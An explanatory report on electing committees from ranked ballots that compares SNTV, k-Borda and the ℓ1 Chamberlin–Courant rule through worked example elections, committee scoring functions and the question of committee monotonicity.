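# SNTV, k-Borda and the ℓ1 Chamberlin–Courant rule: three ways to elect a committee from rankings

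## Electing a committee from rankings: the setting and its purposes

In a multiwinner election, or committee election, voters choose several winners at once from a longer list of candidates. Parliamentary elections are the familiar case. A university department choosing which applicants to interview faces the same formal problem, as does an airline picking films for a long flight. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, offers many rules for such elections. Three of them are easy to state and often elect quite different committees: the single non-transferable vote (SNTV), which counts first places; k-Borda, which adds up points for every place in the rankings; and the ℓ1 Chamberlin–Courant rule (ℓ1-CC), which scores a committee by the member each voter likes best.

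### Rankings, committees and scores

An election consists of m candidates and n voters, and each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. A candidate's position in a ranking is 1 if the voter puts that candidate first, 2 if second, and so on down to m. Before the vote, the organisers fix a number k, and a committee is any set of exactly k candidates. The candidates need not be people, so two films or five fire stations can also be a committee. A voting rule takes the rankings and k and returns at least one committee. If it returns several, they tie for the win. In practice someone then has to break the tie, but theorists mostly leave it unbroken and list every committee that could win under some way of breaking ties.

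Voters rank candidates, not committees. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, notes that one could treat each possible committee as a single option and have people rank those. But with 20 candidates and 5 seats, every voter would have to rank 15,504 committees. A ranking of candidates is much shorter, but a voter cannot use it to say that she wants two candidates only together, or never together. A separate literature uses approval ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates she finds acceptable. It has its own version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which is easy to confuse with ℓ1-CC.

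Many rules start from a scoring vector (s₁, s₂, …, sₘ), which lists the points a candidate earns for each position in a voter's ranking. A lower position never earns more points than a higher one, and first place earns more than last. A candidate's score is the sum of the points from all voters. The vector (1, 0, …, 0) gives the plurality score, which is the number of voters who rank the candidate first. The vector (m−1, m−2, …, 0) gives the Borda score, where each voter gives a candidate m minus the candidate's position, which equals the number of candidates the voter ranks lower.

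Suppose three voters rank four candidates. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c, d; voter 2 ranks them a, b, d, c; and voter 3 ranks them c, b, a, d.

| Candidate | Plurality score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |
| b | 0 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| c | 1 | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 |
| d | 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |

Candidates b and d are nobody's first choice, so both have a plurality score of zero, but b's Borda score is within a point of the highest. If three seats go to the candidates with the highest plurality scores, a and c are elected, and b and d tie for the last seat. The committees {a, b, c} and {a, c, d} therefore tie as winners.

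### What a fixed number of seats can force

All three voters in that example rank b above d, which means that b Pareto-dominates d. When a rule chooses one winner, requiring it never to choose a dominated candidate is a very mild demand, since every voter would be happier with someone else.

A rule that fills k seats cannot always exclude a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. Suppose every voter has the ranking a, b, c, d and there are two seats. Any committee of two includes at least one member other than a, and every voter ranks that member below a. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014) accept this in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* as a consequence of requiring exactly k winners. The voters may even prefer a alone to a and b together, but the committee must have two members.

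Gassi and Steffen (2024), in *Multi-winner rules analogous to the Plurality rule*, give a version of the demand that can always be met, which they call k-efficiency. It requires that a candidate be left out if at least k others dominate that candidate. Any single voter's top k candidates meet it, because a candidate's dominators must all rank higher in that voter's ranking, and nobody in the top k has more than k−1 others above them. The condition is weak, however. In the three-voter election, a and b both dominate d, but c does not, because voter 2 prefers d to c. With three seats, k-efficiency therefore allows {a, c, d}, although every voter ranks the excluded b above the elected d.

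The other option is to let the committee's size vary. *The Complexity of Multiwinner Voting Rules with Variable Number of Winners* (2017) lists tasks where a fixed k makes little sense, such as a first screening of items for an expert, or a search for all candidates who meet most of a set of criteria. One rule for the second task elects every candidate approved by at least half of the voters. All three rules in this report assume a fixed k, which suits electing a parliament with a size set by the constitution or choosing films for an aircraft with limited room for them.

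### What the committee is for

In their survey chapter *Multiwinner Voting*, Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017) distinguish three main purposes for a committee. They argue that a rule suited to one purpose may do badly at another. A good rule for shortlisting, for example, would probably elect a parliament that represents voters poorly.

Individual excellence is the aim when the voters act as judges and want the strongest candidates. The standard example is a shortlist for interviews. Someone will later examine the finalists more closely and perhaps choose just one, so only each candidate's own quality matters at this stage. "Excellence" here means these voters' opinion of the candidates and does not presuppose an objectively correct ranking.

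Diversity is the aim when every voter should find something in the committee that suits her. The airline's films are the usual example, and Faliszewski and colleagues add fire stations. A single station is best placed in the city centre, where the average drive to the rest of the city is shortest, but a city with five stations should not necessarily build them all there.

A parliament should be proportional, with each member representing roughly n/k voters, so that everyone's vote carries about the same weight. These voters may live in the same district, or they may be scattered across the country and share only an opinion.

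Two near-identical candidates, x and x′, show the difference between a shortlist and a film selection. Suppose ten voters fill two places from x, x′ and a third candidate, y. Six voters rank y last, three of them with x first and three with x′ first. The other four rank y first, two of them with x second and two with x′ second.

Suppose the candidates are job applicants. Any reason to interview x is about as good a reason to interview x′, and six of the ten voters think both are better than y. Inviting x doesn't make inviting x′ less valuable, because the department wants to hire the best person and either could be that person. So both should be on the list. If the voters thought poorly of x, both should be left off for the same reason. The exception is when only one place is left, so only one of the two can be invited.

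Now suppose they are films. With x and x′ on board, the four passengers who wanted y get their second choice. If y replaces x′, those four get their favourite, the three who liked x′ best watch x, which is nearly the same film, and the remaining three notice no change. Including x′ as well as x therefore added almost nothing. However, a rule that works from rankings cannot tell how alike the two films are. The ballots show only that x and x′ are next to each other in every voter's order, and two quite different films could produce exactly the same ballots.

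Choosing films for an airline and electing a parliament seem more alike, since both should offer something to all sorts of voters. They differ in whether larger groups should get more seats. Suppose 100 voters elect a committee of five, so that each seat corresponds to 20 voters. Eighty voters share one outlook, and the other twenty form four groups of five, each with its own outlook. A proportional committee gives four seats to the eighty and one to the other twenty. The most diverse committee has one member for each of the five outlooks. Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) state in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that when diversity is the goal, larger groups should not receive more seats. An airline has no reason to care whether equally many people watch each film, but a parliament in which one member represents eighty voters and another represents five would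 violate most people's idea of equal votes.

This classification has become standard. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) gives excellence, diversity and proportionality as the three objectives that researchers study most. The categories are not sharply separated, however. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) assign common rules to the three purposes and call their own assignment subjective. They put k-Borda under excellence, SNTV under both excellence and diversity, and the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which they apply to approval ballots, under both diversity and proportionality. Chamberlin and Courant presented their rule as a means of proportional representation, but Faliszewski and colleagues say that it is not proportional and treat it as a rule for diverse committees.

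Real tasks also mix the purposes. An employer may want a shortlist that has the strongest applicants and does not discriminate against minorities, and then neither a pure excellence rule nor a pure diversity rule fits. Other tasks fit the whole scheme poorly. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) considers a department that votes on which guidelines to put into a common code. Every guideline binds everybody, so liking some of them does little for a group that must also follow the rest. The Chamberlin–Courant rule depends on the idea that each voter has "her" member on the committee, which applies poorly to this case.

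### Axioms, and how the comparison began

Theorists use axioms to compare rules without running them on every conceivable election. An axiom is a precisely stated property that a rule either has or lacks, and one counterexample is enough to show that a rule lacks it. Some axioms demand little more than basic fairness. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on which voter cast which ballot, and neutrality requires that it not depend on the candidates' names. Grossi remarks that no axiom is really beyond question, and this matters in practice for committees. Elkind and colleagues stress that one can judge whether a property is desirable only with a specific application in mind.

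Committee monotonicity, for example, requires that no winner lose her seat when the committee grows by one. This is almost essential for a shortlist, because an applicant good enough for a list of five is good enough for a list of six. But it can do harm when a city is choosing where to put fire stations. If the city can afford only one station, it should build in the centre. If it can afford two, the best plan may be to build one on each side of town and none in the middle. In that case, a rule that picks the best plan for each budget violates the axiom. So a rule that satisfies more axioms is not necessarily better.

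The comparison of these rules has a fairly short history. Older work on collective choice covered the selection of several options but did not fix the number of winners. Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, complained that social choice theorists had hardly touched the theory of representation. They wanted a body whose discussions, as well as its decisions, would represent the electorate, and they proposed a variant of the Borda rule to select it. In 1992 Dan Felsenthal and Zeev Maoz compared four procedures for electing exactly k winners, including SNTV and k-Borda, on properties adapted from single-winner elections. *An axiomatic characterization of Borda's k-choice function* (Debord, 1992) characterizes k-Borda by its axioms, extending H. P. Young's 1974 theorem on the ordinary Borda rule.

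A 2014 conference paper by Elkind and colleagues provided the systematic comparison. It tested ten rules, including all three discussed here, against one list of axioms to assess which rules suit parliaments, shortlists and film selections. A longer version, *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015), added to the analysis and discussed the earlier literature, and the journal version followed in 2017. The survey by Faliszewski and colleagues, also published in 2017, turned the three applications into the three general purposes.

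## The three rules defined and run on one election

The election below has twelve voters, four candidates and two seats. SNTV, k-Borda and ℓ1-CC each elect a different committee, with no ties.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 3 | d, c, a, b |

We name each group of voters after its favourite candidate. The a group has five voters, the b group has four and the d group has three. No voter ranks c first, but eight of the twelve rank c second.

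### Scoring candidates one at a time: SNTV and k-Borda

SNTV elects the k candidates with the highest plurality scores. A voter's lower choices have no effect, so in real SNTV elections voters mark only one name. The vote is "non-transferable" because it stays with that candidate. Under the single transferable vote (STV), by contrast, votes for eliminated candidates pass to the voters' next choices, and so do the surplus votes of candidates who have more than they need to be elected.

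k-Borda elects the k candidates with the highest Borda scores. In symbols, if posᵥ(c) is the position of candidate c in voter v's ranking, then

Borda score of c = Σᵥ (m − posᵥ(c)),

where Σᵥ means the sum over all voters. With four candidates, each voter gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Candidate | Plurality score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5·3 + 4·2 + 3·1 = 26 |
| b | 4 | 5·1 + 4·3 + 3·0 = 17 |
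| c | 0 | 5·2 + 4·1 + 3·2 = 20 |
| d | 3 | 5·0 + 4·0 + 3·3 = 9 |

SNTV elects {a, b}, and d misses a seat by one vote. k-Borda elects {a, c}. No voter ranks c first, but c gets points from every voter. Candidate b gets 12 points from b's supporters but only 5 from the other eight voters, all of whom rank c above b.

Half of c's 20 points come from a's supporters, who already have their favourite on the committee. k-Borda counts those points in full, so it is better suited to choosing a shortlist than to choosing films.

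Elkind and colleagues note that Puerto Rico uses a variant of SNTV, and that Formula 1 racing and the Eurovision Song Contest use points systems much like Borda's. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* (Boratyn and Stolicki, 2026) lists only STV, SNTV and a few marginal uses of k-Borda as ranked rules in national politics, so no country elects its parliament by ℓ1-CC.

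### Scoring whole committees: ℓ1-CC

Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, call k-Borda a candidate-based rule, because it elects each member separately. They call the Chamberlin–Courant rule committee-based, because it elects the committee as a unit. To score a committee S under ℓ1-CC, first find each voter's representative, the member of S whom she ranks highest. Then add up the Borda points that voters give their own representatives, ignoring all other members:

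score of S = Σᵥ (m − position of v's representative in v's ranking).

The committee with the highest score wins.

Elkind and colleagues define the rule through an assignment function Φ, which gives each voter v one candidate Φ(v) and uses at most k different candidates in all. The rule looks for the assignment that maximises

ℓ1(Φ) = Σᵥ (m − posᵥ(Φ(v))).

The two definitions agree because, for a fixed committee, the best assignment gives every voter her favourite member. The words "at most k" cover elections in which fewer than k candidates are enough. For example, if all voters rank a first, then a alone achieves the maximum, so all committees that include a are tied.

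With four candidates and two seats, there are six possible committees. The table shows who represents each group and how many points each voter in that group contributes.

| Committee | a's 5 supporters | b's 4 supporters | d's 3 supporters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a, 3 | b, 3 | a, 1 | 15 + 12 + 3 = 30 |
| {a, c} | a, 3 | a, 2 | c, 2 | 15 + 8 + 6 = 29 |
| {a, d} | a, 3 | a, 2 | d, 3 | 15 + 8 + 9 = 32 |
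| {b, c} | c, 2 | b, 3 | c, 2 | 10 + 12 + 6 = 28 |
| {b, d} | b, 1 | b, 3 | d, 3 | 5 + 12 + 9 = 26 |
| {c, d} | c, 2 | c, 1 | d, 3 | 10 + 4 + 9 = 23 |

The winner is {a, d}, with 32 of the 36 points that twelve voters could give if each had their first choice on the committee. It wins even though nine voters rank d last and d has by far the lowest Borda score. Those nine voters have a to represent them, and ℓ1-CC counts only each voter's representative, so d's presence does not reduce the points they give.

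The three highest-scoring committees all include a, so the winner depends on who takes the other seat. On its own, a would earn 26 points. Adding d gives d's three supporters their first choice instead of their third, a gain of 2 points each, or 6 in all. Adding b moves b's four supporters up only one place, for a gain of 4. Adding c moves d's supporters from their third choice to their second, for a gain of 3, and doesn't help the other nine voters, who all prefer a to c. The committee of a and d therefore wins with 32 points, even though b has more supporters than d, because each of d's supporters gains more.

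If there were only one seat, k-Borda and ℓ1-CC would both elect the candidate with the highest Borda score, because the single winner would represent every voter. In larger elections the number of possible committees grows quickly, and finding the best one under ℓ1-CC is computationally hard.

### What "ℓ1" means

The name comes from another way of keeping the same score. Let a voter's dissatisfaction be her representative's position minus 1, so that it is 0 if her favourite represents her, 1 if her second choice does, and so on. For {a, d} the dissatisfactions of the twelve voters, group by group, are

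(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

The ℓ1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values, which is 4 for the voters' dissatisfactions here. If a voter ranks her representative in position i among m candidates, her satisfaction is m − i and her dissatisfaction is i − 1, which add up to m − 1. With twelve voters and four candidates, total satisfaction and total dissatisfaction therefore add up to 36, here 32 + 4. Because this sum is fixed, a committee that maximises total satisfaction also minimises total dissatisfaction, so ℓ1-CC minimises the ℓ1 norm of the dissatisfactions.

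A variant of the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which Elkind and colleagues call ℓmin-CC, maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied voter. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2014) introduced it in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*. They associate maximising total satisfaction with the economist John Harsanyi, a defender of utilitarianism, and ℓmin-CC with the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its least advantaged members fare.

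In the twelve-voter election, ℓmin-CC ties {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c}, since each gives every voter at least her second choice. Eight voters get only their second choice on {b, c} and four do on {a, d}, but ℓmin-CC treats the two committees as equally good. The number of voters who share a ranking also has no effect on the result. If a thousand more voters joined with the ranking a, c, b, d, {b, c} would still tie for the win, although 1,005 voters would rather have a.

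ℓ1-CC adds up positions in rankings and involves no geometric distance, although "ℓ1" is also a name for the "Manhattan" distance between points on a street grid. In *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation*, Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013) compare the rule with the facility location problem, in which a city places a fixed number of facilities and each resident uses the nearest. They name the distance metric and the cost of setting up a facility as essential differences. Suppose one resident's two nearest sites are 1 and 2 kilometres away, and another's are 1 and 30 kilometres away. If each has to use the second-nearest site, the first resident travels 1 kilometre farther and the second travels 29 kilometres farther, but ℓ1-CC counts each of them as one point worse off.

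More generally, Borda points treat every step down a ranking as equally bad, and the ballots don't show whether voters feel that way. Betzler and colleagues say that choosing a proper measure of misrepresentation is far from trivial, and a different choice can change the result. If voters are content with their first choice and equally unhappy with anyone else, dissatisfaction is either 0 or 1. Under this measure, {a, b} wins with three dissatisfied voters, while {a, d} leaves four. SNTV also elects {a, b}, and the formulas at the end of this section show why the two results match.

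### Ballots that leave candidates out

The definitions so far assume complete rankings, but real voters often rank only a few candidates. SNTV still works as long as they name a first choice. The two rules that use Borda points also need a score for unranked candidates. Lieberman and Jones use two models from earlier work. The pessimistic model gives each unranked candidate 0 points. The optimistic model scores each one as if the voter had ranked that candidate next, so if she ranks l candidates, each of the others gets m − l − 1 points.

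This choice can decide an election. Suppose that d's three supporters rank only d. Under the pessimistic model they give 0 points to every other candidate, and ℓ1-CC still elects {a, d} with 32 points, ahead of {a, b} with 27. Under the optimistic model they give 2 points to each of a, b and c. They now count as fairly well represented by a or b, so {a, b} rises to 33 points and d loses the seat. k-Borda elects {a, b} under both models, because c no longer gets more points than b from these three voters. Lieberman and Jones do not claim that either model is better.

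### The case for one representative per voter

ℓ1-CC depends on the idea that a voter needs only one good member on the committee. Chamberlin and Courant argued for this in 1983 from an ideal of direct democracy, which they thought representative bodies should approximate. Hinz (2022), in *Proportional representation*, reconstructs their argument.

In an ideal assembly of all citizens, anyone can speak before the vote, but people stay quiet if someone else has already put forward their view. Each view therefore needs to come up in the debate, but not more often because more people hold it. The debate matters in its own right because participants learn from it and form their final preferences there. Chamberlin and Courant also drew on the nineteenth-century writer Simon Sterne, who held that the sovereignty of individuals requires their presence, in person or through someone else, at every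 stage of the political process. If nobody voices a minority's opinions in the debate, the decision loses some of its legitimacy, even if the minority would have lost the vote anyway.

They concluded from this that each voter has an equal claim to one representative who suits her as well as possible. This representative presents the voter's views, responds to new arguments roughly as the voter would, and votes accordingly. Betzler and colleagues quote them as saying that voters judge candidates by their ability to take part in a way "consistent with how the individuals would wish to act were they present". On this account, a second like-minded member adds little to the discussion.

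Chamberlin and Courant objected to letting voters judge committees as wholes because the majority would then choose a committee entirely to its own taste, and minority opinions would disappear from the debate. They therefore compared committees from each voter's point of view using a representation axiom, under which committee S is more representative of a voter than committee T if and only if S has a member who represents her better than anyone in T does. By this standard, a's supporters are indifferent between {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}.

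The axiom ranks committees for one voter at a time, so it cannot settle whether a gain for d's supporters outweighs a loss for b's. To compare them, Chamberlin and Courant added up Borda points across voters, which requires the assumption of equal steps. The argument about deliberation supports considering only each voter's representative, but it gives much less support to adding Borda points.

Hinz finds the appeal to direct democracy convincing but doubts that one person can represent all of a voter's interests. A voter may agree with one member about taxes and with another about schools, and she cannot express that in a single ranking of candidates. Hinz suggests that the argument might work better for parties, and Chamberlin and Courant allowed for using their rule to elect parties.

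### Weighted votes in the assembly

ℓ1-CC does not require members to represent equal numbers of voters. In {a, d}, candidate a represents nine voters and d represents three. If each had one vote, d could block every proposal that a supported. Chamberlin and Courant wanted minorities to be heard in debate but majorities to prevail in decisions, so they proposed that each member cast one vote for each voter she represents. Here a would cast nine votes and d three. Later work on the rule mostly omits these weights.

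Burt Monroe rejected weighted voting in 1995 and insisted on one vote per member. His rule keeps the Borda points but requires all members to represent the same number of voters, up to rounding, so some voters are represented by someone other than their favourite member. With two seats and twelve voters, each member represents six. The score of {a, d} falls from 32 to 26, because three of b's supporters must be represented by d, whom they rank last. The score of {a, b} falls only from 30 to 28, and {a, b} wins under Monroe's rule.

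Another problem with the weights is that a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from her power to decide. With three quarters of the votes, a wins every division, so d has no power. Betzler and colleagues note that proportional weights are known to give too much power to the voters of large constituencies. They mention an alternative, based on a 1946 result by Lionel Penrose, in which a member's weight is the square root of the number of voters she represents. Poland argued for such weights in the European Union's Council of Ministers. In the twelve-voter election, a would have a weight of 3 and d about 1.7, and a would still win every vote. In an assembly of two, the member with more weight always wins, so the choice of formula matters only in larger assemblies.

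Feld and Grofman (1986), in *On the Possibility of Faithfully Representative Committees*, call a weighted committee faithful if, for every pair of alternatives, it makes the same choice as the whole society would, by the same margin. For m alternatives, a faithful committee of at most m(m − 1)/2 members always exists, but they show that Chamberlin and Courant's procedure does not guarantee one.

Weighted voting makes the majority prevail only to the extent that representatives vote as the people assigned to them would. In the twelve-voter election, suppose a's five supporters favour a bill and the other seven voters oppose it. If a and d vote as their own supporters wish, the bill passes by nine votes to three, although most voters oppose it. Those nine votes include four from voters who put b first. These four voters are assigned to a, but a is only their second choice and may disagree with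 them on any particular bill.

### The rules as committee scoring functions

All three rules are what Elkind and colleagues call committee scoring rules. Each voter's ranking gives the positions of the k committee members, written in increasing order as (i₁, i₂, …, iₖ). The first entry, i₁, is the position of her representative. A committee scoring function f turns this list into points. If some entries get smaller and none gets larger, f must not give fewer points. A committee's score is the sum of these points over all voters, and the committee with the highest score wins.

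Write α(1) = 1 and α(i) = 0 for every other position i. The three functions are then

- SNTV: f(i₁, …, iₖ) = α(i₁)
- k-Borda: f(i₁, …, iₖ) = (m − i₁) + (m − i₂) + … + (m − iₖ)
- ℓ1-CC: f(i₁, …, iₖ) = m − i₁

For example, one of b's supporters ranks the candidates b, a, c, d. She puts the members of {a, b} in positions (1, 2), so that committee gets 1 point under SNTV, 3 + 2 = 5 under k-Borda and 3 under ℓ1-CC. She puts the members of {a, d} in positions (2, 4), so that committee gets 0, 2 and 2 points under the same three rules. The totals over all twelve voters are as follows.

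| Committee | SNTV | k-Borda | ℓ1-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | **9** | 43 | 30 |
| {a, c} | 5 | **46** | 29 |
| {a, d} | 8 | 35 | **32** |
| {b, c} | 4 | 37 | 28 |
| {b, d} | 7 | 26 | 26 |
| {c, d} | 3 | 29 | 23 |

In *Committee Scoring Rules*, Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018) illustrate such functions with a shop that has room for k T-shirt designs and wants to sell as many shirts as possible. If customers buy a shirt only when it is their favourite of all the designs on the market, the shop should use SNTV. The example extends to the other two rules if a customer buys a design with a probability that falls evenly from 1 for her favourite to 0 for her least favourite. If she considers only the displayed design she likes most, expected sales are proportional to the ℓ1-CC score. If she considers every design on display and may buy several, expected sales are proportional to the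 k-Borda score.

A rule is separable if its function has the form γ(i₁) + … + γ(iₖ), with the same γ for every committee size. The committee's score is then the sum of its members' own scores, so the best committee consists of the k highest-scoring candidates. k-Borda is separable, with γ(i) = m − i. Bloc, under which each voter gives one point to each of her top k candidates, is not separable because its γ changes with k. In the twelve-voter election, c gets no points under Bloc with one seat and 8 points with two. Elkind and colleagues call rules like Bloc weakly separable.

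A rule is representation-focused if f depends only on i₁. ℓ1-CC is the standard example. It isn't separable, because what a candidate adds depends on who else is on the committee. Candidate d adds 6 points when a is already on the committee, but only 3 when c, whose own score is 20, is there instead.

SNTV is representation-focused because its formula, α(i₁), uses only the representative's position. It is also separable, with γ = α, because the sum α(i₁) + α(i₂) + … + α(iₖ) always equals α(i₁). No voter puts two candidates first, so every term after α(i₁) is zero. SNTV elects the candidates with the most first places, or equivalently the committee that gives the most voters their favourite as representative.

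Faliszewski and colleagues prove that SNTV is the only rule in both classes, apart from degenerate rules that for some numbers of candidates and seats give every committee the same score. In outline, the proof starts with a committee of at least two members that includes a voter's first choice. If the rule is representation-focused, replacing one of the other members cannot change the points this voter gives the committee. If the rule is also separable, those points are a sum over members, so the replacement must earn the same number of points as the member who left. Every position from second to last must therefore earn the same, and only first place can earn more, which makes the rule SNTV up to a change of scale.

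Boratyn and Stolicki describe the rules with two lists of numbers, one for the points each position earns and one for the weights of a voter's best, second-best and later committee members. k-Borda and ℓ1-CC both use Borda points, but k-Borda gives every member a weight of 1, while ℓ1-CC gives 1 to the voter's best member and 0 to the rest. Other rules fall between these two, such as the q-HarmonicBorda rules that Faliszewski and colleagues discuss, which give a voter's t-th favourite member a weight of 1/t^q. With q = 0 the rule is k-Borda, and as q grows it approaches ℓ1-CC.

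With two seats, only the weight of the second member varies. In the twelve-voter election, k-Borda's committee {a, c} wins when this weight is above 1/4, and ℓ1-CC's committee {a, d} wins when it is below 1/5. Between 1/5 and 1/4, the winner is {a, b}, which SNTV also elects.

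## What happens when the committee gains a seat

In the twelve-voter election, no candidate loses a seat as the committee grows. With one seat, all three rules elect a. For the second and third seats, SNTV adds b and then d, k-Borda adds c and then b, and ℓ1-CC adds d and then b. SNTV and k-Borda never drop a member when the committee grows, but ℓ1-CC does in some elections, and theorists disagree about whether that is a fault.

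### The condition, with and without ties

A rule that always returns exactly one committee is committee monotone if, in every election, its committee of size k + 1 contains its committee of size k. This property is also called enlargement consistency or, in the literature on sharing out parliamentary seats, house monotonicity.

When several committees can tie, Elkind and colleagues require two things for every k:

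- Upward: every winning committee of size k is part of some winning committee of size k + 1.
- Downward: every winning committee of size k + 1 contains some winning committee of size k.

Suppose candidate a alone wins the one-seat election, and {a, b} and {b, c} tie for two seats. The upward condition holds because {a, b} contains a. But a coin toss could pick {b, c}, and a would then lose her seat because the committee grew. The downward condition excludes this case because {b, c} contains no winner of the one-seat election. Grossi observes that the upward condition is enough for rules that never leave a tie. The two conditions are equivalent when only one committee of each size wins.

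Careless tie-breaking can make even a rule that has the property violate it. If b, c and d tie for second place behind a under SNTV, an organiser could pick {a, b} for two seats and {a, c, d} for three, which drops b. The organiser can prevent this by using the same tie-breaking order of candidates for every committee size.

### Rules that take the top of a ranking

Elkind and colleagues prove that a rule is committee monotone exactly when it is a "best-k" rule, which ranks all the candidates in an order that does not depend on k and elects the top k. A rule that leaves ties may use several rankings, and the top k candidates in each form a winning committee. In the earlier three-voter election, where b and d had no first places, SNTV uses the rankings a, c, b, d and a, c, d, b, so two committees tied for three seats.

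One half of the proof is immediate. Adding the next candidate in the ranking to the top k gives the top k + 1, and removing the last candidate from the top k + 1 gives the top k, so both conditions hold.

For the other half, suppose a rule is committee-monotone and W is any winning committee of size k. By the downward condition, W contains a winning committee of size k − 1, which contains one of size k − 2, and so on down to a single candidate. By the upward condition, W is contained in a winning committee of size k + 1, and so on up to the committee of all candidates. These committees form a chain that grows by one member at a time. If the candidates are listed in the order they join, W is the top k of the list. Across the lists from all such chains, every winning committee is the top of some list, and the top of every list is a winning committee because every committee in a chain wins.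 So the rule is a best-k rule.

The theorem doesn't require the ranking to be good. A rule that ignores the ballots and elects the first k candidates in alphabetical order is also committee monotone.

SNTV ranks candidates by plurality score and k-Borda by Borda score. Neither score depends on k, so under both rules a winning committee can gain a seat without losing a member. Bloc gives a candidate one point for each voter who ranks it in their top k, so its scores can change with k. Elkind and colleagues show how this can cost a member its seat, using four ballots: a, b, c; b, c, a; a, c, b; and c, b, a. With one seat, a wins with two points, against one each for b and c. With two seats, b and c have three points each and a still has two, so {b, c} wins.

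*Committee Scoring Rules*, by Faliszewski and colleagues, proves that only separable committee scoring rules are committee monotone. ℓ1-CC is not separable, so it violates committee monotonicity in some election. SNTV is the only nondegenerate rule that is both separable and representation-focused, so every other nondegenerate representation-focused rule fails committee monotonicity too.

### Four ballots on which ℓ1-CC drops its winner

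Elkind and colleagues give a small election in which ℓ1-CC fails. The last two columns show the points each voter gives her representative.

| Ranking | Committee {c} | Committee {a, b} |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b, d | 2 | 3 |
| b, c, a, d | 2 | 3 |
| a, c, d, b | 2 | 3 |
| b, c, d, a | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 12 |

With one seat, c wins with 8 points, ahead of a and b with 7 each and d with 2. With two seats, {a, b} wins with 12 points, the maximum for four voters, because it includes every voter's first choice. The pairs {a, c} and {b, c} score 10, and the three pairs that include d score 8. So c is the only winner for one seat but is not on the only winning committee for two.

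Every voter ranks c second, which makes c the best single representative. But once a and b are both on the committee, c represents nobody and adds no points. With three seats, c can win a seat again, but only in a tie, because {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} both score 12 even though every voter prefers c to d.

No committee-monotone rule can elect c alone for one seat and {a, b} for two. SNTV elects {a, b} for two seats, but for one seat it ties a and b, each of whom one voter ranks last. k-Borda elects c for one seat and must then keep c for two, so two of the four voters are represented only by their second choice. Measured in ℓ1-CC's points, monotonicity here means losing either one point with one seat (7 instead of 8) or two points with two (10 instead of 12).

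Elkind and colleagues use the same ballots to show that ℓmin-CC and Monroe's rule fail in the same way, electing c when there is one seat and {a, b} when there are two. The failure therefore doesn't depend on adding up satisfaction across voters, or on letting members represent unequal numbers of voters.

### Black's argument about the centrist

The economist Duncan Black had already described a political version of this case in 1958. He placed voters and candidates on a line from left to right and assumed single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter likes candidates less the farther they are from her favourite on either side. For one seat, the natural choice is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters to her left as to her right. For two seats, Black thought a moderate left-winger and a moderate right-winger would represent society better. If the centrist kept her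 seat, the other member would come from one side, and voters on the opposite side would be neglected.

Here is an election with five candidates, p, q, r, s and t, in order from left to right.

| Voter | Ranking | Points from {r} | Points from {q, s} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | p, q, r, s, t | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate left | q, r, p, s, t | 3 | 4 |
| Centre | r, q, s, p, t | 4 | 3 |
| Moderate right | s, r, t, q, p | 3 | 4 |
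| Far right | t, s, r, q, p | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 14 | 17 |

ℓ1-CC follows Black's advice. It elects r for one seat and {q, s} for two, ahead of the pairs that include r, which all score 16. k-Borda elects r and then {q, r}, so the far-right voter still has only her third choice. SNTV ties all five candidates, because each has one first place.

Unlike in the four-ballot election, someone loses here when the committee grows. The centre voter had her favourite and now has her second choice, while the other four voters each move up one place. She could reasonably complain that she lost her favourite because a seat was added. This can happen under ℓ1-CC because the rule maximises the total score across voters. That total never falls when a seat is added, since the old committee plus any new member would score at least as much as before.

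Black's conclusion also depends on where the voters are. If two more voters share the centre voter's ranking, {q, s} scores 23 and every pair that includes r scores 24, so the centrist keeps her seat. The argument therefore shows only that a representative pair may have to exclude her.

Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable in some elections under Rank-JR, a standard of fair representation. Rank-JR requires that if at least n/k voters all rank the same candidate in their top r, the committee must include at least one candidate whom someone in that group ranks in their top r.

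Suppose four voters have four different favourites and all rank d second. With four seats, n/k is 1, so each voter counts as a group and all four favourites must win, which leaves no seat for d. With two seats, n/k is 2. If d were not elected, at least two voters would also be without their favourites. Two such voters both rank d second, so the committee would have to include someone from their top two places, but those places hold only d and their unelected favourites. So d must win a seat when there are two and lose when there are four, which is impossible under a committee-monotone rule. If these five are the only candidates, ℓ1-CC also elects d for one or two seats and drops d for four.

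### Is dropping a winner a fault?

Much of the earlier literature treated failures of committee monotonicity as paradoxes. Staring (1986) described an election in which no candidate is on more than one of Bloc's committees of two, three and four. Ratliff (2003), in *Some startling inconsistencies when electing committees*, found that committees of different sizes can be disjoint, or overlap in any manner, under rules designed to find a set of candidates whom majorities prefer to the rest.

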